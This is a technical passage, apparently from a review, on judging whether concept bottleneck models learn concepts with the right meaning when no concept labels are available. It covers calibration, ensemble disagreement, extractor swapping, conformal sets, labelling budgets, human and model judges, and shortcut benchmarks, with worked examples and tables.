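Much of the species information seems to come from outside the local patch. Small patches also make some real concepts, such as shapes and patterns, harder to recognise, so removing shortcuts explains only part of the drop. Changing the network may have had other effects too. Adding a label loss to the 33-pixel model raised the probe's species accuracy to 55% but lowered concept accuracy to 70.6%, which suggests that label training pushed the concepts away from their annotated meaning.

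Two other design choices had less clear effects. Giving all concepts one shared set of features lowered both concept accuracy and the probe's accuracy. In a separate experiment, the lengths of the feature and concept vectors accounted for 99.7% of the variation in an ordinary bottleneck's concept scores. Fixing both lengths left concept accuracy almost unchanged but cut species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%. The lengths may have carried species information, or the inference layer may have become harder to train because fixing the lengths confines the scores to a narrow range.

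### No leak, wrong bird part

The 33-pixel model can't bypass its concepts, and the species information in them is close to the reference level. Because each value comes from one patch, the researchers could check where the model's evidence came from. For concepts that were present and correctly predicted, they counted how often the patch lay within about 34 pixels of the right body part in a 224-pixel image.

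| Body part | Species-level labels | Per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With species-level labels, the model often used the head to predict labels for the body, wings and tail. The head is a good indicator of the species, and the species determines every label. Per-image labels reduced this bias, but results for the tail and legs remained poor.

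Blurring gave similar results. On a scale from −1 to 1, the local model's values for head concepts fell by 0.76 when the researchers blurred the head, but its values for other concepts fell by only 0.14 when they blurred the relevant part. The concept embedding model's values, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.03 on average, compared with 0.02 for a random blur. Yet blurring the relevant part changed this model's predicted species in 19% of cases, so someone looking at the concept values would not have seen why.

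Closing the leaks therefore doesn't ensure correct grounding. The swapped driving extractor, for example, has no encoding gap and no bypass gap if it outputs only 0 or 1.

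## Use confidence and calibration without concept labels

Task labels are enough to measure label calibration, but measuring concept calibration requires gold concept labels. Good label calibration doesn't establish that the concepts are well calibrated, as the XOR task demonstrates.

Suppose one model reads both bits correctly and another flips both. Each gives a probability of 0.99 to every bit value it predicts. If the bits are 1 and 0, the correct model gives "different" a probability of 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.98. The flipped model swaps the 0.99s and the 0.01s, so it gives "different" the same probability.

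| | Correct model | Flipped model |
|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Label ECE | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Confidence in each bit | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Entropy of each bit | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits |
| Concept accuracy | 100% | 0% |
| Concept ECE | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Only the last two rows differ, and both require gold concepts. The two models give the same label probabilities on every input and have the same confidence in every bit, so any score that depends only on these is equal for both. This also rules out temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence that divides a model's raw scores by a constant, because the constant that best fits the task labels is the same for both models.

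### What we can compute

We can compute confidence, entropy and variance from a single model. For a yes-or-no concept with probability c, the variance is c(1 − c). All three measures rank predictions in the same order because each depends only on how far c is from 0.5, so it makes little difference which one we use.

A model can also output a separate uncertainty score, but that score isn't necessarily better. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) shows test images on which a probabilistic concept bottleneck model often assigns low uncertainty to concepts that are hard to see. These are only examples, but they are a reason to look at some images before trusting such a score.

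Training several models gives a range of probabilities for each concept. We can also test one model under changed conditions, for example by adding fog to street photographs. If "red light" stays at 0.98 after the fog has hidden every traffic light, the value must depend on something other than the lights. A drop in confidence is less informative, because the swapped driving extractor would also lose confidence once the fog hid the pedestrians.

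### Disagreement as an estimate of error

Under one assumption, we can estimate how often two training runs are wrong from how often they disagree. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers and compared their predictions on unlabelled test images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, networks that differed only in their starting parameters had an average error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of images. When the networks also had separate training data, their average error was 33.6% and they disagreed on 34.8% of images.

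The researchers proved that average disagreement equals average error if the ensemble is calibrated. Here, the ensemble's probability for an answer is the share of runs that give it. The proof is short for a yes-or-no question:

1. Take all the images on which a share q of the runs answer "present".
2. Two random runs disagree on such an image with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).
3. If the ensemble is calibrated, the object is present in a share q of these images. A random run is wrong about them with probability 1 − q.
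4. The object is absent from the other images, and a random run is wrong about those with probability q.
5. The average error is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, the same as the disagreement.

If q is 0.9, for example, both rates are 18%. If the ensemble isn't calibrated, the two rates can differ by at most a form of calibration error that counts the probabilities of all classes. For the networks with different starting parameters, this limit was 9.8 percentage points and the actual difference was 3.0.

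Kirsch and Gal (2022) object in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the method is circular, because checking the calibration assumption requires labels for the data we want to evaluate, and with those labels we could measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this but think calibration is a reasonable assumption when the test data resemble the training data.

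Kirsch and Gal also show that disagreement is the error the ensemble predicts for itself. For class probabilities p(k), it equals the average of 1 − Σ p(k)², which doesn't depend on the true labels. In their example, class A is correct 70% of the time, but the model gives it a probability of only 0.2. If we draw answers from the model's probabilities, the predicted error is 1 − (0.2² + 0.8²) = 32%, while the actual error is 62%.

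In tests of 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and a related dataset with different images, calibration got worse on both datasets as disagreement rose, so the theorem guarantees least where an error estimate would be most useful. But the actual error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, which supports using disagreement to rank inputs even when we can't trust it as an error rate.

### Why the estimate can fail completely for concepts

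Training a classifier on labels favors correct predictions of those labels, but training a model on task labels may not favor correct concepts. Suppose 95% of runs learn one grounding of a concept and 5% learn another. On images where the two groundings give different values, two randomly chosen runs disagree 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of the time, whichever grounding is right.

| Grounding that training favours | Disagreement | Error, averaged over runs |
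|---|---|---|
| The right one | 9.5% | 5% |
| The wrong one | 9.5% | 95% |

Neither row contradicts the theorem, because the ensemble isn't calibrated in either. It gives 0.95 to a value that is always right in the first row and always wrong in the second. The two rates would match over a set of 100 such concepts if training favoured the right grounding for exactly 95 of them, since 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 95% = 9.5%. Using disagreement to estimate concept error requires assuming something like this, which the task labels can't confirm.

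For two groundings, one of them right, a disagreement of d is consistent with two average error rates:

(1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2 and (1 + √(1 − 2d)) / 2

The two possible error rates are both 50% when the disagreement rate d is 50%, and they move towards 0% and 100% as d falls. In the XOR experiment by Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf, 55% of runs flipped the bits, so the expected disagreement of 49.5% was close to the average error of 55%. High disagreement is therefore a roughly correct estimate of the error rate in this setting, while low disagreement means the typical run is either almost always right or almost always wrong.

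### Uncertain models and ambiguous inputs

A concept probability near 0.5 can have two causes. The training data may contain too few similar inputs (epistemic uncertainty), or the input may be unclear even to people (aleatoric uncertainty). Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, give the example of a restaurant review that reads "The waiter was efficient, I suppose." A model's probability for this sentence may be near 0.5 because "I suppose" was rare in its training data, or because readers would disagree about whether the sentence is praise.

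Their model, CREDENCE, uses separate parts of the network to measure the two kinds of uncertainty:

1. A pre-trained language model encodes the text.
2. Five small extractors, which differ in settings such as their size and dropout rate, each predict every concept.
3. The lowest and highest of the five probabilities form an interval for each concept. The variance of the five measures the model's uncertainty.
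4. A separate output predicts how ambiguous the text is. It learns this from disagreement between human annotators.
5. A linear inference layer predicts the label from the average concept probabilities.

A credal set is a set of possible probabilities, such as the interval from 0.6 to 0.8. We can find the range of scores for a label by using the end of each interval that gives the lowest score, then the end that gives the highest. Suppose a car stops when 3 × "red light" − 2 × "green light" − 0.5 is above zero. If "red light" is between 0.6 and 0.8 and "green light" is between 0.1 and 0.3, the score is between 0.7 and 1.7, so the car stops in every case. If "red light" could be as low as 0.2, the lowest score would be −0.5. The score could then fall on either side of zero, and the car could abstain.

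The CREDENCE experiments used four text datasets. The main one, CEBaB, contains restaurant reviews that people annotated for food, service, ambiance and noise. About half of these annotations are "unknown". The next table compares methods on CEBaB. The CREDENCE version in the table is built on the language model RoBERTa. The last two columns are rank correlations.

| Method | Label accuracy | Model uncertainty and label errors | Ambiguity and "unknown" annotations |
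|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 70.4% | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 70.6% | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Ensemble of bottlenecks | 71.0% | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Deep ensemble without a bottleneck | 71.1% | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| CREDENCE | 71.6% | 0.29 | 0.79 |

CREDENCE's large lead in the last column comes mostly from its extra labels. When the researchers removed the ambiguity output, the correlation fell to 0.36, and the best version that didn't use annotator disagreement reached 0.52. For the model-uncertainty column, Mukherjee and colleagues average the uncertainty over all concepts and correlate it with whether the predicted sentiment is wrong, so the result doesn't show whether an uncertain concept is more likely to be wrong. That correlation was only 0.07 on a dataset of 28 emotions.

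They also divided the CEBaB reviews at the median of each score.

| | Low ambiguity | High ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Low model uncertainty | 78.8% correct | 85.7% correct |
| High model uncertainty | 56.6% correct | 65.3% correct |

The recommended policy is to automate the decision when both scores are low, collect more training data when only model uncertainty is high, ask a person when only ambiguity is high, and abstain when both are high. But accuracy is about 20 points lower when model uncertainty is high, and among those reviews, the unambiguous ones have the most errors. To avoid wrong labels, it makes more sense to abstain whenever model uncertainty is high.

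In another test, the researchers corrected the five concepts with the highest scores. On SST-2, a dataset of film reviews with 20 concepts, choosing them by ambiguity raised label accuracy by 19.1 points, while choosing by model uncertainty raised it by 2.1. They report a similar difference on CEBaB, 18.7 points against 6.4. This is puzzling because CEBaB has only four concepts, so correcting the top five should correct all of them under either ranking. The SST-2 result is also uncertain because a language model supplied the concept labels.

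CREDENCE needs concept labels to train its extractors, so it doesn't solve the problem of missing labels. An interval from 0.97 to 0.99 also isn't guaranteed to contain the true probability, because the five extractors share a language model and a set of annotations and can all make the same mistake.

### Connect an extractor to another model's classifier

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose a test that needs only task labels. They train several bottleneck models, connect the concept extractor of one to the inference layer of another, and measure label accuracy. Accuracy should hardly change if both models use the concepts in the same way, but an extractor will work badly with any other layer if it encodes information in a way that only its own inference layer can use.

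The experiments used synthetic images of coloured shapes, with ten concepts and five classes. Each extractor was trained jointly with its inference layer, using different values of λ, the weight of the concept labels in training.

| λ | Accuracy with own layer | Accuracy with another layer | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

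With weak concept supervision, the models still predicted the labels almost perfectly, but their concepts were little better than guesses. Measuring accuracy after swapping in another model's layer revealed this without concept labels. This accuracy varied widely between pairings, with a standard deviation of over 20 points in the two lower rows, so a single swap isn't enough.

Failing this test doesn't prove that the concepts are meaningless. With weak supervision, two runs may learn the same concepts in a different order, which makes their parts incompatible. Matching the outputs before exchanging the layers rules out this explanation. An extractor may also score badly because it is weak. In the bird experiment described below, the weakest extractor reached 67.5% with its own layer and between 66.3% and 66.9% with the others. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez compare these results with what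 each layer achieved with its original extractor, up to 71.8%, which makes the loss look much larger. Comparing them with the extractor's own 67.5% is fairer.

Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because all the extractors may share the same mistake. On the bird dataset, exchanging layers lowered average accuracy only from 70.7% to 70.2%, and the researchers conclude that concept detection there is mostly reliable. But they trained on the usual species-level labels, which, as Saralajew and colleagues found, can lead a model to judge a bird's wings by its head. If every extractor does this, exchanging layers will not reveal it. The test is also of little use when the inference layer is a fixed rule, because every model then has the same layer.

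The same study tries to prevent private codes by training one extractor with five inference layers, each of which ignores a random 20% of the concepts at every training step. With λ at 0.1, this raised accuracy with another model's layer from 26.1% to 48.6%, but concept accuracy only from 56.6% to 62.3%, so the test result improved more than the concepts themselves. Adding a penalty for relying on unreliable concepts raised accuracy with another model's layer slightly further, to 50.5%. This penalty requires gold concept labels, because it measures reliability by each concept's accuracy on validation data.

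### Trace an uncertain label to a concept

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also show how to find which concept makes a prediction uncertain without using concept labels. They run five extractors through the same inference layer and measure how much the predicted labels disagree. They then replace one concept's value with the average of the five and measure again. The reduction in disagreement shows how much of it comes from that concept.

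One example is a photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, which the model misclassifies as a shiny cowbird. All five extractors predict black plumage, but their probabilities for grey legs are 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99, a disagreement of about 0.68 bits. Averaging this concept removed more of the label's uncertainty than averaging almost any other concept in the experiment.

Across the bird images, disagreement about concepts was closely related to disagreement about the label (rank correlation 0.93), and predictions with more label disagreement were more often wrong. As with CREDENCE, this is evidence about errors in the predicted label. It helps us find concepts that affect unreliable decisions, but it doesn't tell us whether a concept the extractors agree on is right.

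### What conformal guarantees cover

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. On held-out inputs with known answers, we score how badly each right answer fits the model's prediction. We then set a cutoff at or above about 90% of these scores, with a small correction for sample size. For a new input, we include every answer that scores no worse than the cutoff. If the new inputs come from the same source as the held-out ones, the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time on average.

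The guarantee applies only to the kind of answer we have labels for. In the driving example, the swapped extractor gives probability 0.98 to every concept value it chooses, and all four kinds of image are equally common. The score is 1 minus the probability given to the right answer. If we calibrate with action labels, all the scores are below 0.04, and each prediction set contains only the correct action. If we calibrate with gold concepts, half the scores are 0.02 and half are 0.98, so the cutoff is 0.98 and each set contains both "present" and "absent". These larger sets correctly show that the concept predictions are unreliable, but getting this result requires gold concepts.

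*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* describes a model that learns a list of expected concepts for each class and scores the class by the total distance between that list and the predicted concept values. If a class's list includes a red light and no pedestrian, and the extractor predicts 0.7 and 0.2 for these concepts, the distance is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. An image that is far from every class gets an empty prediction set, which is a natural reason to abstain. The coverage guarantee applies to the class, and training the extractor still requires concept annotations.

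Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, give guarantees for concepts that a language model proposes and an object detector looks for in each image. They choose the detector's confidence threshold using only class labels. The guarantees limit the average of three losses, which measure whether the selected concepts fit the image better than other classes' concepts do, cover the class's candidate list, and differ from one another. None measures whether a concept is present in the image. Adding a falsely detected concept can't raise any of the three losses and will often lower them. The guarantees therefore don't protect against the false detections that motivated the method.

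Models with logical rules can use them to make their conformal sets consistent. *Neurosymbolic Conformal Classification* (Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia, 2024) introduced several techniques for this. According to *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026), this earlier work covers only labels. The newer method builds sets for both concepts and labels and revises the concept set to agree with the label set. In the driving task, if "stop" is the only possible action, the rule excludes the combination with neither object but leaves the other three possible, so it can't distinguish the correct extractor from the swapped one.

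| Method | What it reports | Labels it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal sets of classes | Possible classes, with guaranteed coverage | Class labels for calibration, and concept labels if the extractor learns from them |
| Li and Huai | Selected concepts, with limits on three average losses | Class labels |
| CREDENCE | An interval for each concept, with no guaranteed coverage | Concept labels, and annotator disagreement for the ambiguity score |
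| Standard conformal sets of concepts | Possible concept values, with guaranteed coverage | Gold concepts for calibration |

### Bayesian and evidential models

A Bayesian method assigns a probability to every possible model and updates it according to how well the model predicts the data. In the XOR example, the correct and flipped models predict every label equally well, so the labels never change the odds between them. If the two start equally likely, an exact Bayesian calculation still gives each bit a probability of 0.5 after any number of labels. This is the right amount of doubt, but practical approximations such as Monte Carlo dropout often fail to reproduce it.

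Evidential models output a distribution over probabilities. For a yes-or-no concept, this is usually a Beta(a, b) distribution. Its mean is a / (a + b), and a larger a + b means more evidence. Beta(2, 2) and Beta(200, 200) both have a mean of 0.5, but the second represents much more certainty that the probability is close to 0.5.

This certainty is hard to interpret. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies the method to clicks on search results, reports that the distribution can collapse to a single point during training without early stopping and an extra entropy term. It also cites an argument that evidential learning is a useful heuristic, not an exact measure of what a model doesn't know. In the CEBaB comparison by Mukherjee and colleagues, an evidential network's uncertainty correlated with label errors at 0.14, lower than for either kind of ensemble.

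### Rank, abstain and report

Confidence is most useful for deciding which concepts to inspect first. Park and colleagues justify starting with the most uncertain ones by assuming that prediction error rises linearly with entropy. That assumption is plausible for ordinary mistakes, such as those caused by noisy annotations, but not for reasoning shortcuts. It is therefore better to rank concepts first by how much separately trained models disagree about them, and then by how much they contribute to uncertainty about the label. Some inspection time should still go to confident predictions, especially for concepts whose values the task labels do not determine.

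If a model can abstain, we can use task labels to choose a confidence threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted cases below, say, 1%. This limits how often the model acts wrongly on similar data, but not how often its explanations are wrong.

Asking a person to verify concepts can resolve some of the cases where a model abstains. Skirzyński and colleagues measured this with images of puzzle boards at two resolutions.

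| Concepts verified | Deferred cases resolved, 50 pixels | Deferred cases resolved, 10 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| One | 19% | 15% |
| Three | 35% | 29% |
| All | 61% | 72% |

Even with every concept correct, the model's predictions remained uncertain for 39% of the deferred boards at the higher resolution. The remaining uncertainty must come from the inference layer, so verifying more concepts can't remove it.

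A report should never present low entropy as evidence that a concept has the right meaning. An accurate statement would be: "The extractor gave its chosen values for 'red light' an average probability of 0.98. We had no concept labels to check them against." It also helps to say whether the model treats its concepts as independent. If it does, its low entropy may be a result of that design, as van Krieken and colleagues showed.

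## Test the proxies against a few labels and against data with known concepts

A proxy tracks meaning if it ranks models, concepts or inputs in roughly the same order as concept accuracy does. To test this, we compute both on data with known concepts and compare the rankings. A small labelled sample of the real inputs is the best place to start, because the result then doesn't have to carry over from a different kind of data.

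### What a hundred labels can settle

If an extractor is right on a share p of n randomly chosen images, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 100 labels and 70% accuracy, the margin of error is 9 percentage points, so the true accuracy is probably between 61% and 79%. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels. The formula assumes independent images, but driving data comes in video clips, so labels on 100 frames from ten clips give much less information than labels on 100 independent images.

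A hundred labels are enough to distinguish a 95% accurate concept from a 50% accurate one, but seldom enough to choose between two similar extractors. Suppose two extractors disagree on 12 of the 100 images, and the first is right on nine of those and the second on three. The first is six percentage points more accurate on this sample, but two equally accurate extractors would split 12 disagreements at least that unevenly about 15% of the time.

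Mistakes in the labels also lower the measured accuracy. If annotators are right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the extractor's, an extractor with a true accuracy of 90% will agree with them on 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% of images. Having two people label some of the same images gives a rough estimate of this effect.

Rare concepts are the main difficulty. If a concept is present in 2% of images, a random sample of 100 contains about two positives and has a 13% chance of containing none. If an extractor finds both positives, that is weak evidence that it works well, since an extractor that detects only 22% of positives would still find both about 5% of the time. We would have to label about 1,500 randomly sampled images to get 30 positives.

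The same 100 labels are more useful for testing a proxy than for measuring accuracy on a concept. Suppose several models give a value for "red light" on every image, and we label 50 images on which they agree and 50 on which they disagree. If the extractor is right on 45 of the images with agreement and 30 of those with disagreement, the difference in accuracy is 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 16. Disagreement then clearly helps to find errors on this data, even though neither accuracy is known precisely. If the two groups had similar accuracy, disagreement would be little help in finding errors for this concept.

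### Choosing which images to label

Stratified sampling divides the images into groups and draws a set number from each, so that the sample includes rare but important cases. The simplest way to group the images is by the extractor's output. Here is an invented example with 10,000 images and 100 labels.

| Output for "pedestrian" | Images | Labelled | Labelled images with a pedestrian | Estimated pedestrian images |
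|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 300 | 50 | 40 | 240 |
| Absent | 9,700 | 50 | 1 | 194 |

The extractor finds an estimated 240 of 434 pedestrian images, or 55%. It is right on 89 of the 100 labelled images, but the results have to be weighted by group size, which gives an estimated accuracy of 97.5% over all 10,000 images.

The 55% is very uncertain because the estimate of missed pedestrians comes from one image. If the second sample had contained no pedestrians, the estimated detection rate would have been 100%, and if it had contained two, 38%. It helps to split the large "absent" group again, for example by whether other models report a pedestrian, and to label more of the images where a miss is likely.

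Labelling the most uncertain images first is an efficient way to correct a model, as BEARS showed when it picked the objects to label in a puzzle, but it gives a biased estimate of accuracy. If models disagree on 100 of 1,000 images, and accuracy is 50% on those and 90% on the rest, overall accuracy is 86%. Someone who labels only the disagreements will measure 50% and will never see an image on which all the models are confidently wrong. Part of the labelling budget should therefore go to a random sample that nobody uses for training.

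### One labelled image per concept

Very few labels can be enough to rule out a shortcut during training. Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, use a single labelled image for each concept value, called an anchor. Their method, Soft-PNet, works as follows:

1. A network turns the anchor and some altered copies of it into vectors. The average of these vectors is the prototype for that value.
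2. The network turns each new image into a vector too. The probability of a value is proportional to exp(−d²), where d is the distance to its prototype.
3. For each training input, the method takes combinations of concept values that fit the known label and weights them by these probabilities.
4. Training moves the network's predictions towards the weighted average.

Suppose the label for two handwritten digits is their sum, 10. Nine pairs of digits fit this label equally well. If the first image is closest to the prototype for 3 and the second to the prototype for 7, these anchors give the pair (3, 7) most of the weight.

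The researchers compared Soft-PNet with an earlier method that searches the same combinations without anchors. Soft-PNet raised digit accuracy from 27% to 96% on MNIST-Even-Odd and from 32% to 99% on small Sudoku boards of handwritten digits. The earlier method still classified 76% of the boards correctly as valid or invalid. A valid four-by-four board stays valid under all 24 ways of renaming its digits, so the board labels can't determine which digit is which.

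The anchors' own contribution to the gain is less clear. Galván-López and colleagues call removing them the most damaging change they tried, but digit accuracy on the boards fell only to 90%. It fell to 73% when they kept the anchors but considered just one combination at a time. A model with no information about the digits' names should not reach 90%, so the version "without anchors" probably still used the labelled images elsewhere in its training.

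The tasks used digits, boards of digits and simple geometric scenes, where one image shows a concept clearly. A street photograph is harder to use as an anchor. If the only labelled image of a pedestrian shows someone on a zebra crossing, the pedestrian prototype may represent the crossing instead. Two anchors with different surroundings would be safer. Anchors are also part of the training data, so a model's success on them is not evidence that it has the right concepts.

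### People as judges

When gold labels are too expensive, researchers often ask people to rate a sample of concepts. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, set an early example. Their method, LaBo, asks the language model GPT-3 for descriptions of each class and uses CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to score each description against an image. Crowd workers then judged the descriptions by two measures:

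- **Factuality** is the share of ten images of the class that the description fits.
- **Groundability** is the share of the ten images with the highest CLIP scores for the description that it really fits.

Three workers rated each of 100 descriptions per dataset, on 11 datasets. On ImageNet, LaBo scored higher on both measures than vocabularies taken from WordNet and Wikipedia. But average factuality across the 11 datasets was only 24%, so a typical description fitted two or three of the ten images of its own class. Yang and colleagues also give examples of concepts that no image could confirm, such as a flower being "named after the city of barberton". Another of that flower's top three concepts is the scientific name of a different flower, the dandelion.

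Groundability is closer to a test of meaning than factuality, which judges the descriptions. The swapped driving extractor would score zero on groundability for "red light" if its top ten images showed only pedestrians. But a concept that fires on zebra crossings and is named "pedestrian" would score 100% if all ten images included people. The ten images that activate a concept most strongly often show everything typical of a scene together. The test is much harder to pass by accident if raters see images from the whole range of activations, including some on which the concept does not fire.

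### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model can label every image for every concept, but its accuracy depends heavily on the data. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, by Debole and colleagues, compares the labels from three such models with expert labels. In the table, precision is the share of a model's answers of a given kind that are right, and recall is the share of true cases the model finds. Both are averaged over concepts.

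| Judge | Rendered objects (Shapes3D): precision, recall | Faces (CelebA): precision, recall | Birds (CUB): precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.97, 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.66 |

Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes text descriptions, is the best judge for birds but a poor one for rendered objects, even though colours and simple shapes should be easier to detect than plumage. The researchers suspect that artificial images look too different from its training data. Anyone who tested it only on synthetic scenes would have rejected it for birds too, and good results on birds alone would have made it seem reliable for faces.

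The high scores on birds may also be inflated, because the script that asks LLaVA about concepts includes a class name, which can reveal the species-level gold concepts. As with corrections, a judge should see only the image.

These models were fairly small, and Debole and colleagues note that larger ones might do better. A newer judge needs the same check, because it can do well on average and still do no better than guessing on a particular concept. This happened with the language model that Skirzyński and colleagues used to correct concepts.

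### Scores for automatic explanations

Automatic scores for unnamed features usually measure coherence or predictability. In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) build small bottlenecks by choosing a few features from a large sparse autoencoder (SAE). Their "concept consistency" score takes the inputs that activate each concept most strongly, measures how similar they are in meaning, and averages the result over all concepts. It doesn't measure agreement between models or with a definition, and it doesn't depend on gold labels or concept names.

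The consistency score depends on how one computes it. For the same features on a set of dog breeds, it was 0.34 when the researchers compared image regions and 0.11 when they compared whole images. Differences between methods are therefore meaningful only if all the methods are scored the same way. In one such comparison, features chosen with the full procedure scored 0.36, and features chosen at random scored 0.27.

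One of Stammer and colleagues' examples shows that a consistent feature can have the wrong name. An automatic naming system called the feature a fuel nozzle or a car's fuel inlet, but several of its strongest images seem to show the handle of a chainsaw. The feature responds consistently to mechanical fixtures with handles, so a consistency check would not reveal a wrong name. They recommend that a person check the names, which is practical for a few dozen features but not for thousands. They also warn that their method chooses features to reproduce an existing classifier's behaviour, including any shortcut it uses.

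For text, they use a score that does test the description. One language model describes a feature from the documents that activate it most. A second model reads only the description and predicts how strongly the feature fires on new documents. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. On news articles, the chosen features averaged 0.47 in one setting, against 0.33 for all the active SAE features. In another setting, with a different language model, the chosen features averaged 0.09, below the 0.16 for the active features.

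A correlation of 0.47 leaves most of the variation unexplained, so such a description is at best a rough summary. A high score would not settle the meaning either, unless the new documents or images include cases that separate the likely alternatives, such as people away from crossings. (Plausible scores on networks with random weights, described earlier, are another reason for caution.)

### How to correlate a proxy with concept accuracy

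On data with known concepts, we can test a proxy on whole models as well as on individual images:

1. Train a varied set of models, with different seeds, architectures and amounts of concept supervision.
2. Compute the proxy for each model without using the gold concepts.
3. Use the gold concepts to compute concept accuracy.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the two, first across models and then across the concepts of each model.

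The correlation across models matters when choosing between trained models, and the correlation across concepts matters when deciding which concepts to distrust. A proxy may work well for one of these decisions and fail for the other.

Here is an invented example with five concepts from one driving ensemble.

| Concept | Disagreement in bits | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Green light | 0.02 | 98% |
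| Cyclist | 0.05 | 52% |
| Red light | 0.10 | 95% |
| Obstacle | 0.25 | 88% |
| Pedestrian | 0.40 | 70% |

The rank correlation between disagreement and error is 0.4, but it would be 1 without "cyclist". The models have all learned the same wrong reading of "cyclist", which is the case a user most needs to know about. The accuracy of the concepts that pass a threshold is therefore worth reporting alongside the correlation. If we trust every concept with disagreement below 0.15 bits, the trusted concepts have an average accuracy of 82% and the others 79%, so the threshold is almost useless here.

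Correlations from a few models are also imprecise. With 20 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about 0.07 to 0.77. Repeated runs of one design add little information if they all behave alike.

Debole and colleagues calculated such correlations for 75 trained models (five designs on three datasets, with five runs each). Concept accuracy, measured by AUROC, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with disentanglement, which is high when each learned concept carries information about only one gold concept, and −0.76 with oracle impurity, where lower is better. These figures are hard to reconcile with the abstract's statement that concept accuracy and quality are "not strongly correlated". They better support the introduction's claim that *label* performance is not strongly related to concept quality. The five runs of each design on each dataset gave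 nearly identical scores, so the 75 models are closer to 15 independent ones, and the true value of the 0.86 correlation could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.95.

Disentanglement and oracle impurity both need gold concepts, so their correlation with accuracy doesn't validate a label-free proxy. Label performance is label-free in the relevant sense, because it uses no concept labels. Ranking the five designs by their average label F1 and by their average concept AUROC gives these correlations:

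| Dataset | Rank correlation between label F1 and concept AUROC |
|---|---|
| Rendered objects | 0.87 |
| Faces | −0.67 |
| Birds | 0.46 |

On the rendered objects, the model with the best label score also had the best concepts. On faces, the model with the best label score had a concept AUROC of only 0.41, while another model had 0.75. Five designs are too few to measure the correlation between label score and concept quality well, but its sign changes between the datasets, which is a good reason not to pool datasets or rely on only one. Many of the AUROCs are also below 0.5, so it is safer to use them to rank models than to interpret them as absolute values.

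### Benchmarks that cause the failures on purpose

A synthetic benchmark lets us choose the rule, the images and the possible errors, so we can check whether a proxy detects a known failure. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* introduced rsbench, which does this for reasoning shortcuts. It includes tasks with digits, logic puzzles, rendered objects and driving scenes, and users can change the rule or the combinations that appear in training. Its driving tasks include a rendered counterpart of BDD-OIA, for which the true concepts are known exactly.

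A useful test with rsbench is to train ensembles on two versions of a task, one with shortcuts and one without, and compute the proxy on both. If disagreement is equally high in both, it must come mostly from ordinary errors. If disagreement is low in both but concept accuracy differs, the proxy has failed to detect the shortcut.

Skirzyński and colleagues built their benchmarks to test for other failures, such as missing concepts and leakage. They reviewed 123 papers on concept-based models and found that 72 had used the bird dataset, so much of what researchers believe about these models depends on one set of annotations. In one of their benchmarks, a model sorts pictures of robots into two fictional types. The 7,680 robots differ in nine body parts, and the researchers set how each part affects the type. They can also make a part hard to see, make it rare or leave it out of the vocabulary.

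The next table shows the label accuracy of an ordinary bottleneck with different vocabularies. An ordinary network without concepts reached 88%.

| Vocabulary | No correction | All concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The seven concepts in the true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Twelve concepts that annotators would list | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The same twelve, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Twelve concepts written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |

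The second vocabulary fails because it is incomplete, which high accuracy on the listed concepts could not have revealed. The robots have ten kinds of foot, but only six appear in training, so the annotators' list covers those six. About 40% of the test robots have one of the other four. Even when every listed concept is corrected, the model is right on 77% of these robots, compared with 92% of the rest.

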